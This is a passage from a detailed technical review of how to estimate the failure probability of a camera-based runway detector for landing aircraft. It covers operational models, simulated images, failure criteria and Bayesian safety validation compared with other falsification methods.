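Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two parts of a collision avoidance system whose true domain they already knew, using 622,110 recorded states for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal part. With the threshold set to exclude about 10% of held-back records, the learned domain accepted only 59% of the valid test points for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part. Large areas of the true domain never appeared in the recorded flights. The learned domain can also wrongly include unsafe conditions, because those that appear in the records stay in it.

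Missing conditions matter more in an operational model, because the tester may assume that conditions never recorded never happen. If 10,000 independent approaches include none with an angle above 5 degrees, the $3/n$ rule still allows such approaches to make up as many as about 3 in 10,000. If the detector fails on every approach that steep, those failures alone could exceed a limit of 1 in 10,000.

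Fitting a smooth curve gives probabilities for rare conditions, but those probabilities depend on the shape chosen for the curve. Suppose the approach angle averages 3 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees for 95% of approaches and 1 degree for the other 5%, which are flown in gusty wind or by less practised pilots. The true chance of an angle above 4.5 degrees is then about 1 in 300. A single normal distribution with the same mean and overall standard deviation would give a chance of about 1 in 43,000.

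Correlated conditions cause a similar problem. Suppose the sun is low and ahead on 5% of approaches, and haze is present on 5%. If the two are independent, they coincide on 0.25% of approaches. If half of the low-sun approaches are hazy, they coincide on 2.5%. A detector that can handle either condition alone but not both together would then have a failure probability ten times higher than a model that assumes independence predicts.

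Radar tracks contain no images or weather data, so they can't show how the runway looked to the camera. The developer can calculate the sun's position from the time and place, and can add visibility and cloud from airport weather reports. Worn paint, patches of snow on the runway and a dirty lens are much harder to recover.

The records also over-represent approaches that went well. Barratt and colleagues' program accepts a track as a landing only if it ends close to its nearest point to the runways, and discards any track that fits neither a landing nor a take-off. It would probably discard the track of an aircraft that abandons a bad approach and climbs away. An ILS beam keeps aircraft near 3 degrees, so records of ILS approaches would understate the spread of angles for an aircraft that needs the camera because it has no ILS.

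New kinds of operation have no records. Barratt and colleagues note that a model based on historical data can't be used to test new procedures. For air taxis, which weren't yet in service, *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* builds the distribution from experts' preferences instead. This is a reasonable start, but experts are unlikely to know whether a rare condition occurs once in 1,000 approaches or once in 100,000.

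### How much the choice matters

Durand and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with the BSV study, use the same shapes with different widths. Their standard deviation for the angle is 0.3 degrees instead of 0.5, and for the distance 1.5 miles instead of 1. Both sets of numbers look reasonable. They give very different probabilities for the conditions that are likely to be difficult:

| Condition | Moss and colleagues | Durand and colleagues |
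|---|---|---|
| Angle above 4° | 2.3% | 0.04% |
| Angle above 4.5° | 0.13% (1 in 740) | 0.00003% (1 in 3.5 million) |
| Distance beyond 2 miles | 4.5% | 17.6% |
| Distance beyond 3 miles | 0.26% | 3.8% |

A detector that failed only above 4 degrees would look about 50 times safer under the later model than under the earlier one, while one that failed only beyond 2 miles would look about four times worse. The choice of model could also decide whether a detector passes, even with the same test results. If the limit were 1 failure in 10,000 views, a detector that failed only above 4.5 degrees would have a failure rate 13 times the limit under the earlier model and 350 times below it under the later one.

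The main objection to a failure probability calculated this way is that any error in the operational model carries over directly into the estimate. If the conditions in which the detector fails are twice as common as the model assumes, the true failure probability is twice the estimate. Moss and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that their exact values are "largely dependent on the choice of operational model" and that learning the model from flight data would give a more realistic figure.

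Their reply is convincing for angle and distance. Huge numbers of aircraft positions are on record, and encounter models show that aviation can build and maintain such distributions. The table above is a reason to do that work, since a few thousand recorded approaches should be enough to distinguish a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees from one of 0.5. The reply is much weaker for rare angles, where the shape of the distribution matters more than its width, and for unrecorded aspects of the runway's appearance.

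Until better data exist, a developer could report the failure probability as a range over all the operational models that the evidence allows. Take an invented detector that fails above 4 degrees or beyond 2 miles. Combining the two published widths for each condition gives four models:

| | Distance: 1 mile | Distance: 1.5 miles |
|---|---|---|
| **Angle: 0.5°** | 6.7% | 19.5% |
| **Angle: 0.3°** | 4.6% | 17.6% |

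The two published models give 6.7% and 17.6%, but the full range in the table is 4.6% to 19.5%, so comparing only complete published models would understate the uncertainty. Better data on distance would help most, because changing the distance width moves the result by about 13 percentage points, while changing the angle width moves it by about 2. If distances were spread evenly over the 4 miles, as for a camera running at a steady rate, the result would be over 50%. A developer should therefore decide what counts as one view before refining either width, and should claim to meet a requirement only if the top of the range meets it.

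The extra calculations take little compute because the tester can reweight the surrogate model's predictions without running the simulator again. However, the tester may have run few simulations of conditions that the original operational model treated as unlikely. If another operational model gives those conditions much more weight, the tester needs to run more simulations of them before relying on the new figure.

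A range of angles and distances does not cover conditions such as fog. If there are no data on a condition, the developer can set it to a bad but permitted value and report the failure probability at that value, much as the limit test does for an aircraft's weight. If the result is unacceptable, the developer can exclude the condition from the domain, provided the aircraft or its crew can recognise it in flight.

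## From a set of conditions to a simulated image and a verdict

An operational model describes conditions in numbers, but a runway detector takes an image as input. BSV's estimate therefore depends on how closely the simulator's images resemble real ones. It also depends on the rule for deciding whether the detector's output counts as a failure.

### Following one test

Suppose the search picks a glide slope angle of 3 degrees and a distance of 2 nautical miles, or 3,704 metres. If the tester measures distance along the ground from the aiming point, the camera has to be $3{,}704 \times \tan 3° \approx 194$ metres above the runway. At 5 degrees it would be 324 metres up.

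A renderer needs more than those two numbers to produce an image. The scenario files that Bougacha and colleagues use to generate LARD 2.0 specify the image size and field of view, the runway, the camera's latitude, longitude and altitude, its heading, pitch and roll, and the date and time. A flight simulator also needs the weather.

Moss and colleagues render the view in X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator. The detector returns the runway's corners and a box around it, or nothing. The simulator already has the runway's position, so no human has to label the image. A rule turns the detector's output into $f(x)=1$ for a failure or $f(x)=0$ for a success, and the search receives only that value.

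With their open-source software, the user writes one function that generates an input from a set of conditions and another that reports whether the system failed. Only these functions are specific to runways, so a tester could apply the same search to a different system by rewriting them.

### Why the search runs over conditions

Almost every combination of pixel values is meaningless noise, and a program that searches for failures by changing each pixel separately will tend to find failures in images that no camera would ever produce. A failure at 3 miles on a normal approach path is much more useful. Durand, then Xwing's head of perception, explained in a 2023 talk that the developer could respond to such a failure by using the detector only closer to the runway.

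Searching over conditions also suits the surrogate model, which assumes that similar inputs usually give similar results. This is reasonable for angles of 3.0 and 3.1 degrees, but much less so for pixel values. A slight turn of the camera barely changes the scene, but it moves every edge in the image and so changes many pixels.

The disadvantage is that one rendered image has to represent every real image the camera might take from that position, and those images vary with sensor noise, passing cloud shadows and dirt on the lens. If the detector would miss the runway in 30% of them, a single test would still return either 0 or 1. Durand and colleagues agree that developers should consider robustness to small variations, because they can occur in normal operation. BSV has a version for systems that can give different results under the same conditions, so a tester could add random noise to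 each image and use that version.

### The detector Xwing described in 2023

Moss and colleagues describe the detector only as a convolutional neural network, a type of network that looks for patterns in small patches of an image. Durand and colleagues describe theirs more fully, as a Keypoint R-CNN, a standard design that finds objects and marks specific points on them.

The detector starts with a backbone network, ResNet-50, which converts the image into maps of visual features such as edges and textures. A feature pyramid combines the maps at several scales, which helps because the same runway may be 7 pixels wide in one image and 140 in another. Another part of the detector proposes regions that could contain a runway. For each promising region, the detector outputs a box, a confidence score and the runway's four corners.

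Xwing started with a network already trained on large public collections of photographs, including one labelled with the positions of human joints. It then trained the network on about 23,000 real runway photographs and 5,000 synthetic images. During training, the program randomly blurred, rotated and recoloured the images, and added effects such as fog, snow and sun flare. Training could run for up to 90,000 steps, but the developers kept the version from around step 50,000 because it performed best on a separate validation set of real photographs.

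The detector discards any detection with a confidence score below 0.7. In 2023, Durand and colleagues reported an average precision of 0.89 for the boxes and 0.99 for the corners on the validation set. Average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of reported runways that are correct with the share of real runways that the detector finds. These scores are averages over several standards of accuracy, from loose to strict.

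These scores describe one prototype in 2023 and are weak evidence of what detectors can do now. They are probably also slightly too high, because the developers used the same validation set to choose the final version. They can't be converted into a failure probability, because the validation photographs did not follow the operational model and an average over several standards doesn't give the chance of missing a runway under any one of them.

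### What counts as a failure

Moss and colleagues count only misdetections as failures. Their definition sets no minimum for how accurately the box or corners must match the runway. A stricter test could also count:

- False detections, where the detector reports a runway that isn't there, for example on a taxiway.
- Poor overlap, where the detector finds the runway but draws the box badly.
- Excessive position error, where the corners are far enough off to put the aircraft in the wrong place.

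The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the reported box and the true box divided by the total area they cover:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area of union}} .$$

It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that don't touch. Common thresholds for a correct detection are 0.5 and 0.75.

An example shows how much the choice of rule matters. A camera on a 3-degree approach path is 2,000 metres from the threshold of a runway 45 metres wide and 3,000 metres long. In the image format used for LARD 2.0, the runway fits in a box about 20 pixels wide and 32 pixels tall. For simplicity, we assume that the pose estimator calculates distance only from the width between the near corners. The table shows four possible outputs for this image.

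| Detector's output | Misdetection rule | False detection rule | IoU of at least 0.75 | Distance within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing above the confidence cut-off | Fail | Pass | Fail | No estimate |
| Correct corners, but a box 30 pixels wide | Pass | Pass | Fail (0.67) | Pass |
| Corners and box both 18 pixels wide | Pass | Pass | Pass (0.90) | Fail (11% too far) |
| Correct corners and box, plus a second box on a taxiway | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

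The 18-pixel result is the most worrying because a slightly narrow runway is still plausible, so the health monitor might accept it even though the estimated distance is about 220 metres too long. A real pose estimator uses all four corners and should be less sensitive to this particular error, but an error of a pixel or two still matters much more when the runway is 20 pixels wide than when it is 140.

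Results for LARD 2.0 show how the threshold affects a real detector's score. Bougacha and colleagues scored the same 80,002 detections from one model at both thresholds, and its average precision fell from 0.97 at an IoU of 0.5 to 0.81 at 0.75.

Counting only misdetections also makes the result easy to improve without making the detector safer. Lowering the confidence cut-off from 0.7 to 0.3 would turn some misdetections into successes, but it would also let through more false detections, which the rule doesn't count. A detector that drew a box on every image would never fail a rule that checks only whether it reported something. A tester should therefore fix the cut-off before the search and report the false detection rate at that cut-off.

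The best argument for the narrow rule is that the health monitor and the comparison with other navigation sources can catch a wrong position, but neither can provide a position when one is missing. This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but the developer then needs separate evidence that those checks catch enough errors. The errors they miss could be more dangerous than a misdetection. The notional hazard analysis by Durand and colleagues allows the aircraft to have an erroneous position in at most 1 in 10 million approaches, but allows the detector to miss the runway in 1 in 10,000.

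BSV can work with stricter rules. Moss and colleagues note that the method extends to any measurement $v(x)$ with a safety limit $c$:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v(x)\ge c,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For a position rule, $v(x)$ would be the error in metres and $c$ the largest acceptable error. The tester would also have to count a missing estimate as a failure. Saving the detector's full output from every simulation lets the tester apply a new rule without rendering the images again. But a search guided by misdetections may have run few tests where position errors are largest, so the tester would probably need to run some more simulations for the new rule.

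### How well simulated images represent real ones

Even a well-chosen rule gives the wrong result if the detector responds differently to a simulated runway than to a real one. The detector may miss a runway because its texture looks artificial, or find one easily because the simulator left out the glare and worn paint that would have hidden it.

These errors can cancel out in the failure probability, but the result would still be untrustworthy. Suppose the detector fails on 0.5% of views in both simulation and reality, on another 0.4% only in simulation, and on a different 0.4% only in reality. The simulated and real failure probabilities are both 0.9%, but nearly half of the simulated failures would not happen in flight. The developer could spend time fixing those while missing just as many real failures.

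The LARD 2.0 benchmark gives some evidence of how much the image source matters. Bougacha and colleagues generated about 110,000 images from five sources. Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS are virtual globes, which drape satellite images over a terrain model. X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator build the scene in 3D and can also vary the weather and lighting. All five can render images from the same list of camera positions.

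The same coordinates can point to slightly different places in each of the five sources, and an offset of a few metres is enough to make a corner label unusable. For each source, the team therefore rendered a straight-down view of every runway threshold, used a separate detector to find the painted markings, and calculated the coordinates of the corners from their positions in the image. They also removed images with missing markings or badly distorted runways, and camera positions inside hillsides.

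The team used about half of the airports for training and the rest for testing, so no detector could succeed by remembering a particular runway. They then trained eleven detectors with the same design and settings. Five learned from a single source each, five from all but one source, and one from all five.

The detector trained on all five sources had the best average score. The one trained only on X-Plane was clearly the worst, doing well on X-Plane images but poorly on images from every other source. Bougacha and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the simulator's runway models and textures. Detectors trained on ArcGIS or Bing Maps, which both supply flat satellite pictures, did reasonably well on each other's images but less well on the three-dimensional sources. Google Earth, which combines satellite images with three-dimensional buildings, was the best single source.

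This matters for BSV because Moss and colleagues also used X-Plane. However, Xwing trained its detector mostly on photographs and tested it in a simulator, while the benchmark shows how a detector trained in X-Plane performs on other images. The detectors trained on four sources performed closer to the one trained on all five than to those trained on one, which suggests that a detector with varied training data can often work on a renderer it hasn't seen. Using the same simulator for training and testing is still risky, since the detector may do well by learning that simulator's textures.

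None of the five sources is a camera on an aircraft. With the original LARD, Ducoffe and colleagues had already proposed a more direct test, which trains a detector on synthetic images and then tests it on real landing footage of the same runways. For LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues demonstrated a detector in 2025 on a cockpit video of a landing in Lanzarote, an airport outside the dataset. They gave no score, so the demonstration shows only that the detector could be run on real footage.

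Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), from Airbus and the French aerospace school ISAE-SUPAERO, measured performance on real photographs in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*. They trained a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, a detector closely related to Xwing's, on 1,000 real images from 19 airports, on 10,000 X-Plane 12 images from 199 airports, or on both. The test sets contained 200 daytime and 200 night photographs from eight other airports. For the night test, half of the synthetic training images were night scenes, but all the real training images were taken during the day.

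| Training images | Real day photographs (day-only training) | Real night photographs (night scenes added to synthetic images) |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic only | 59.0 | 43.2 |
| Real and synthetic | 65.3 | 43.4 |

The scores are average precision on a scale of 0 to 100. By day, the detector trained only on X-Plane images did about as well as the one trained on photographs. This seems to contradict the LARD 2.0 result, but the synthetic set had ten times as many images and airports as the real one, and both detectors started from a network already trained on ordinary photographs. The result shows that X-Plane images can be very useful for training, but not that a detector responds to them as it does to real photographs.

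The night results are harder to interpret. Synthetic night scenes nearly tripled the score, but it was still about 14 points below the same detector's daytime score. The gap may exist because runways are harder to find at night, or because X-Plane's night scenes don't look enough like real ones. Some labels may also be wrong, because the researchers calculated them from GPS positions.

For BSV, the most useful measurement would be how often one fixed detector gives the same result on a real image and on a simulated image of the same view. Neither study measured this. A detector could have the same average precision on both sets of images but fail on different views in each.

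### Checking the simulator in flight

Moss and colleagues propose measuring this directly. After running BSV, the developer would select a representative set of the simulated points that are safe to fly, photograph the runway from those positions, and compare the detector's outputs on the photographs and the simulated images. Durand and colleagues suggest using the same flights to check the surrogate model's boundary between success and failure.

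For a fair comparison, the developer would have to simulate each view again using the aircraft's recorded position and attitude, the time, and the weather. The detector may then succeed on both the real and simulated images, fail on both, fail only in simulation, or fail only in reality. The selected points should include simulated failures as well as successes, because flights in easy conditions alone would provide little evidence of whether the simulated failures also occur in reality.

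Durand warned in his talk that collecting each point in flight could be expensive. But an aircraft that follows a 3-degree path from 4 miles out at 100 knots, taking one image per second, would capture about 140 views at different distances in a single approach. These views share the same runway, light and weather, so the developer would still need many approaches. After retraining the detector, the developer could reuse the photographs by running the new version on the same pairs of images.

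Neither Xwing paper reports the results of such a check, and no later publication appears to either, as of October 2026. It is therefore unknown how closely simulated results match real ones for this detector.

Even if the results matched on 100 independent pairs of images, by the $3/n$ rule they could still differ on up to 3% of views like those flown, which is 300 times the notional limit of 1 failure in 10,000. Comparing confidence scores and corner positions would reveal more than comparing success and failure alone. If the detector's confidence was 0.95 on the simulated image and 0.75 on the real one, both would pass the 0.7 cut-off, but the real image would pass by a much smaller margin.

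More seriously, the aircraft can't safely fly every angle in the search, which runs from 1 to 7 degrees. Half a mile from the aiming point, an aircraft on a 1-degree path is only 16 metres above the runway's elevation, which leaves little room to clear trees or buildings. On a 7-degree path at 100 knots, it descends at about 1,240 feet per minute, compared with 530 on a normal path. A helicopter or small drone with the same camera could photograph the runway from some of these positions, but it would move and vibrate differently from the aircraft.

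How much this matters depends on where the detector fails. Most of the probability in the operational model lies close to 3 degrees, so a developer could check the simulator for much of the model by flying ordinary or slightly unusual approaches. But if the detector fails mostly above 5 degrees, those flights would test the simulator mainly where the detector works, and the estimate would still depend on simulated failures that nobody had checked against real images.

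## Searching for failures, with likely conditions first

In each iteration of the BSV loop, the program picks three new sets of conditions to simulate. The operational model influences each choice, so the search concentrates on likely conditions first and spreads to unlikely ones later.

### Predicting failures between the tests

BSV's surrogate model is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values at untested points from the values at tested ones. It assumes that nearby points have similar values. A formula called the kernel sets how quickly this similarity fades with distance, and Moss and colleagues use

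$$k(x_i,x_j)=s_k^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{|x_i-x_j|}{\ell}\right),$$

with $s_k$ and $\ell$ both about 0.9. Values one unit apart then have a correlation of 0.33, and values three units apart have almost none (0.04). The same $\ell$ applies in every direction, so if the program measures angles in degrees and distances in nautical miles, one degree matters as much as one mile. Moss and colleagues chose this kernel because it can capture more variation between neighbouring values, which helps when a detector goes abruptly from success to failure.

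For an untested point $x$, the Gaussian process gives a prediction and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. If $z$ lists the values at the tested points $X$, then

$$\text{prediction}=k(x,X)\,K^{-1}z,\qquad \text{variance}=k(x,x)-k(x,X)\,K^{-1}k(X,x).$$

The matrix $K$ holds the kernel's value for every pair of tested points, and $k(x,X)$ holds its value for $x$ paired with each tested point. The prediction is a weighted sum of the earlier results, in which tests closer to $x$ generally count for more. The variance, which measures the prediction's uncertainty, depends on where the tester has already tested but not on the results $z$.

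A Gaussian process can predict any number, including −2 or 5, which make no sense as probabilities. BSV deals with this by converting each result into a logit, the logarithm of the odds of failure. The odds of a certain failure are infinite, so the program first replaces 1 with $1-\varepsilon$ and 0 with $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. A failure then becomes

$$z=\frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

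and a success becomes the same number with a minus sign. The constant $s$ sets how steeply the probability changes with the logit. To turn a predicted logit $\hat z$ back into a probability, the program calculates $1/(1+e^{-s\hat z})$ and rescales it so that $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$ become 0 and 1 again.

For example, with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $s=1$, a failure has a logit of 4.6. If the detector fails the first test, at 5 degrees, the predicted failure probability at the same distance from the runway is 0.83 at 4 degrees and 0.63 at 3 degrees. The standard deviation of the logit rises from 0 at the tested point to 0.85 at 4 degrees and 0.90 at 3 degrees. If the detector then passes a test at 3 degrees, the prediction at 4 degrees drops to exactly 0.5, because the failure and the success are equally close.

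The prediction is also 0.5 wherever there are no tests nearby, because Moss and colleagues start from a logit of zero to represent no prior knowledge. A prediction of 0.5 can therefore mean that the point lies between a failure and a success, or that no tests have been run near it. The uncertainty helps distinguish the two cases.

### Three rules for choosing the next test

In BSV, Moss and colleagues adapt Bayesian optimisation by using three acquisition functions, each of which picks one test per iteration. These replace the usual goal of using a surrogate to find the point where some quantity is highest, which is of little use when the detector returns only 0 or 1, because every failure is equally a maximum. In the formulas below, $\hat f(x)$ is the predicted failure probability, $\hat\sigma(x)$ is the uncertainty, $p(x)$ is the operational model and $t$ is the iteration number.

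Exploration picks the point with the highest value of

$$\hat\sigma(x)\,p(x)^{1/(\alpha t)}.$$

This sends the search to places that it has not tested, which is the only way to discover a separate region of failures. The constant $\alpha$ controls how quickly the influence of the operational model fades. (It has nothing to do with the glide slope angle, for which the operational model uses the same letter.)

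Boundary refinement picks the point with the highest value of

$$\bigl[\hat f(x)\bigl(1-\hat f(x)\bigr)+\lambda\hat\sigma(x)\bigr]\,p(x)^{1/(\alpha t)},\qquad \lambda=0.1.$$

The product $\hat f(1-\hat f)$ is 0.25 when the predicted probability is 0.5, but only 0.09 when it is 0.9 and 0.01 when it is 0.99. The highest scores are therefore along the boundary between predicted success and predicted failure. Testing there shows how large each failure region is, and the small bonus for uncertainty directs tests to the parts of the boundary where the surrogate's predictions are most uncertain.

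Failure sampling draws a point at random, with probability proportional to

$$\hat g(x)\,p(x),\qquad \hat g(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\hat f(x)+\lambda\hat\sigma(x)\ge 0.5,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\hat g$ marks the predicted failure region. The bonus brings uncertain points into this region. For example, a prediction of 0.45 with an uncertainty of 0.6 gives 0.51, which is enough to include the point. Within the region, the draws follow the operational model, so they resemble the failures that would occur in service. Under the BSV study's model, a predicted failure at 4 degrees is about 400 times as likely to be drawn as one at 5 degrees at the same distance. If the surrogate predicts no failures, the program ignores the operational model and samples in proportion to $\hat f+\lambda\hat\sigma$.

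When the system can give different results under the same conditions, a tester can also choose points at random during exploration and boundary refinement. Each point's chance of being chosen is proportional to its score raised to a power, which controls how closely the choices cluster around the highest-scoring point. This spreads the tests along a boundary that noise has blurred.

### How the weighting fades

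In exploration and boundary refinement, the exponent $1/(\alpha t)$ shrinks with each iteration. Any positive number raised to a power near zero is close to 1, so $p(x)^{1/(\alpha t)}$ eventually becomes almost the same for likely and unlikely conditions.

Point A is at 3 degrees, where earlier tests have reduced the uncertainty to 0.2. Point B is at 5 degrees and the same distance, and its uncertainty is 0.9 because there are no tests nearby. With a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, B's likelihood relative to A's is

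$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(5-3)^2}{2\times0.5^2}\right)=e^{-8},$$

or about 1 in 3,000. Only relative likelihood affects the ranking, so we can set A's likelihood to 1. The exploration scores are then:

| $\alpha t$ | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.83 |

At first, A wins easily even though the surrogate already knows much more about it. The scores are equal when $0.2=0.9\,e^{-8/(\alpha t)}$, which gives

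$$\alpha t=\frac{8}{\ln 4.5}\approx 5.3.$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, B overtakes A in the sixth iteration, after 15 tests. In a real search, A's uncertainty would keep falling as the program tested around it, so the switch could come earlier. Moss and colleagues give no value for $\alpha$ in the paper, so we can't tell when their search made this kind of switch.

Raising a normal distribution to the power $1/(\alpha t)$ widens it, multiplying its standard deviation by $\sqrt{\alpha t}$. The standard deviation of the angle grows from 0.5 degrees to 1 degree when $\alpha t$ is 4, and to 5 degrees when $\alpha t$ is 100, which makes the weighting nearly flat between 1 and 7 degrees.

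Failure sampling has no such exponent, so a third of the tests normally follow the operational model at full strength until the end. The fading also can't help the search reach a condition to which the operational model gives a probability of exactly zero, since zero raised to any positive power is still zero. For the search to be able to reach a condition eventually, the tester has to give it some probability, however small.

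### What each rule contributes

Moss and colleagues ran an ablation study, removing functions from the search to measure how much each contributed. They used an artificial problem with two conditions and two separate square failure regions, one less likely than the other. Because they knew the true failure probability, they could calculate the relative error, which is the size of the error divided by the true value. They gave each version of the search 90 tests, divided equally among its functions, and ran it with five random seeds.

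| Functions used | Share of tests that failed | Likelihood of the most likely failure found | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4% | 0.00029 | 0.044 |
| Boundary refinement | 41% | 0.00025 | 0.937 |
| Failure sampling | 71% | 0.00186 | 0.217 |
| Exploration and boundary refinement | 19% | 0.00205 | 0.185 |
| Exploration and failure sampling | 32% | 0.00171 | 0.101 |
| Boundary refinement and failure sampling | 44% | 0.00197 | 0.248 |
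| All three | 30% | 0.00243 | 0.036 |

Boundary refinement did very badly alone. Its relative error was 0.937, not much better than the error of 1 that an estimate of zero would give. Moss and colleagues explain that this function needs exploration to stop it from concentrating on a single failure region. The surrogate still agreed with the true system over 96% of the range of conditions, but this is a weak test because the two squares cover only about 5% of the range. A surrogate that predicted no failures would agree over about 95%.

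All three functions together had the lowest error (0.036), but exploration alone was almost as good (0.044), and the paper doesn't report the spread across the five seeds. Adding just one of the other functions to exploration made the error two to four times larger, which is odd if each function improves the estimate. This is partly because exploration then had 45 tests instead of 90. But it had only 30 in the full combination, which did best, so chance may explain some of the pattern. The ablation is good evidence that the search needs exploration, but it doesn't establish that the other two functions make the estimated probability more accurate.

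Exploration alone found about 4 failures in 90 tests, while the combined method found about 27. The most likely failure found by the combined method was also about eight times as likely as the most likely one found by exploration alone. The combined method would therefore give an engineer much more information for deciding what to fix first.

Moss and colleagues also ran a longer comparison on the same problem, with 999 tests. The full search found failures in 48% of them. Four methods that spread their tests over the range without using earlier results, such as a regular grid, found failures in 4% to 5%. None of the four found a failure as likely as the one the combined search had found with 90 tests in the ablation. They covered the range slightly more evenly than the full search, which concentrated its tests on failures.

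This evidence comes from an artificial problem with only two conditions. Corso and colleagues note that Gaussian processes scale poorly to many dimensions and many tests. The time needed to invert $K$ grows with the cube of the number of tests, so doubling the tests makes this step take eight times as long. Adding conditions also greatly enlarges the space to search. Dividing each range into four parts gives 16 regions for two conditions but 4,096 for six.

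### What other searches reward

Other black-box searches use different rules to decide which failures are worth finding. A hypothetical detector misses the runway at 4, 5 and 7 degrees, all at the same distance. Its confidence scores are 0.65, 0.3 and 0, all below the cut-off of 0.7.

Many falsification programs look for the worst case. Corso and colleagues describe a common measure called robustness, which is positive when the system meets a requirement and negative when it violates it. Its size shows by how much. For the detector, robustness could be the confidence score minus 0.7. Minimising robustness would lead the search to 7 degrees, where it is −0.7. This approach needs no operational model, and because robustness changes gradually, it can guide the search before any failures have been found.

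Researchers have searched for failures in Boeing's TaxiNet, an experimental neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera on the wing. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes how a Berkeley team used a tool called VerifAI to search over six parameters, including the aircraft's starting position and heading. Boeing supplied the network without saying which images it had used for training, so the testers didn't know in advance where the gaps might be.

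A worst-case search may find a failure that almost never happens. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into another car's lane at the last moment. No self-driving system could avoid that collision, so finding it doesn't help the developer much. The paper's method, adaptive stress testing, instead looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure.

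The researchers applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, the aircraft collision avoidance system. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines a failure in this case as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. At each moment in a simulated encounter, the program influences disturbances such as what the other pilot does. It learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. Moss (2021), in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, gives the standard reward, with its usual setting of zero for a failure:

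$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the run ends in a failure},\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without a failure},\\ \ln p & \text{at every earlier step},\end{cases}$$

where $d$ is how far the run came from a failure and $p$ is the probability of that step's disturbance. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that end in a failure, the most likely one has the highest total. Three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each total −6.9. Two with a probability of 0.5 and one of 0.001 total −8.3. The first sequence happens 1 time in 1,000 and the second 1 time in 4,000, so the program favours the first.

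For the imagined detector, adaptive stress testing would return the failure at 4 degrees but would not map the rest of the failure region, which BSV needs for its probability estimate. Its advantage is handling events that build up over time. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) applies it to a small network that steers a taxiing aircraft from images reduced to 8 × 16 pixels. A series of wrong steering commands could take the aircraft off the runway, even though a single one may do little harm. A landing system might similarly cope with one missed image but not with ten seconds of them, and BSV can't detect that because it tests single images.

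Lee and colleagues also developed a version that compares two systems and finds the most likely failure that occurs in one but not the other. This could be useful after a developer retrains a runway detector, since the new version may fix some misdetections and introduce others.

SYSAI, a NASA tool, searches for the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, by He, Yu and colleagues, applies it to a neural network that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway's centreline, again with X-Plane as the simulator. Like BSV, SYSAI chooses its tests with a surrogate model, and its acquisition function concentrates on areas near a safety boundary, much like boundary refinement. The paper doesn't describe any weighting by likelihood, so with the imagined detector, SYSAI would test around the angle where misdetections begin, regardless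 of how many aircraft fly that angle.

Ignoring likelihood makes sense for faults when nobody has good data on how often they occur. He et al. placed a black square 10 pixels wide on the camera image to represent dirt or an insect on the lens. In most positions it had little effect, but near the horizon or the aircraft's front wheel it made the steering much worse. They also varied brightness and contrast together and found that the boundary between success and failure was not a straight line, so separate limits for brightness and contrast could not describe it accurately. In another experiment, the success rate fell sharply after 1 p.m., when the wing began to cast a shadow on the runway.

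One failure in the brightness and contrast experiment occurred because the aircraft had run out of fuel and never moved, which had nothing to do with the camera. An automated search records anything that breaks the rule it is given, so a person still needs to look at the failures before drawing conclusions about the network.

In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann report that each simulated taxi run takes about three minutes, so 999 runs would take about 50 hours. They use the results to set up a monitor that checks the system during operation. If one network performs poorly in the current conditions, the monitor can switch to another network or to a conventional backup. Such a monitor needs an accurate boundary even in rare conditions, because those may be when the aircraft depends on it.

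Zhao and colleagues propose a search whose aim is closer to BSV's. An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a neural network give a wrong answer. Researchers often try to find as many of these as possible, including some that no user would encounter. Zhao and colleagues look for "operational adversarial examples", which have a relatively high chance of occurring in use. This is a stricter condition than being realistic, because a photograph of a runway through orange dust may look real even though such dust is very unlikely at most airports.

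Their plan has five steps:

1. Learn the operational profile and build a dataset that follows it.
2. Select starting images that are both common in use and likely to be near a failure.
3. Make small, natural-looking changes to each image until the network fails.
4. Retrain the network on the failures.
5. Assess its reliability, then repeat from step 2 until it is good enough.

Drawing tests from the profile alone would find few failures, so the third step also uses the network's gradients, which show how to change an image to increase the network's error. Computing them requires access to the network's internals, whereas BSV needs only its outputs. The 2021 paper presents an initial design and a research plan but no experiments testing how well the method works.

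The two methods search at different scales. BSV might test one image at 3 degrees and 2 miles, then move to a different angle or distance. Zhao and colleagues' method would keep that image and vary details such as noise and lighting. A developer could combine them by using BSV to find conditions close to the failure boundary, then testing small variations of images from those conditions.

### Rare failures that do the most harm

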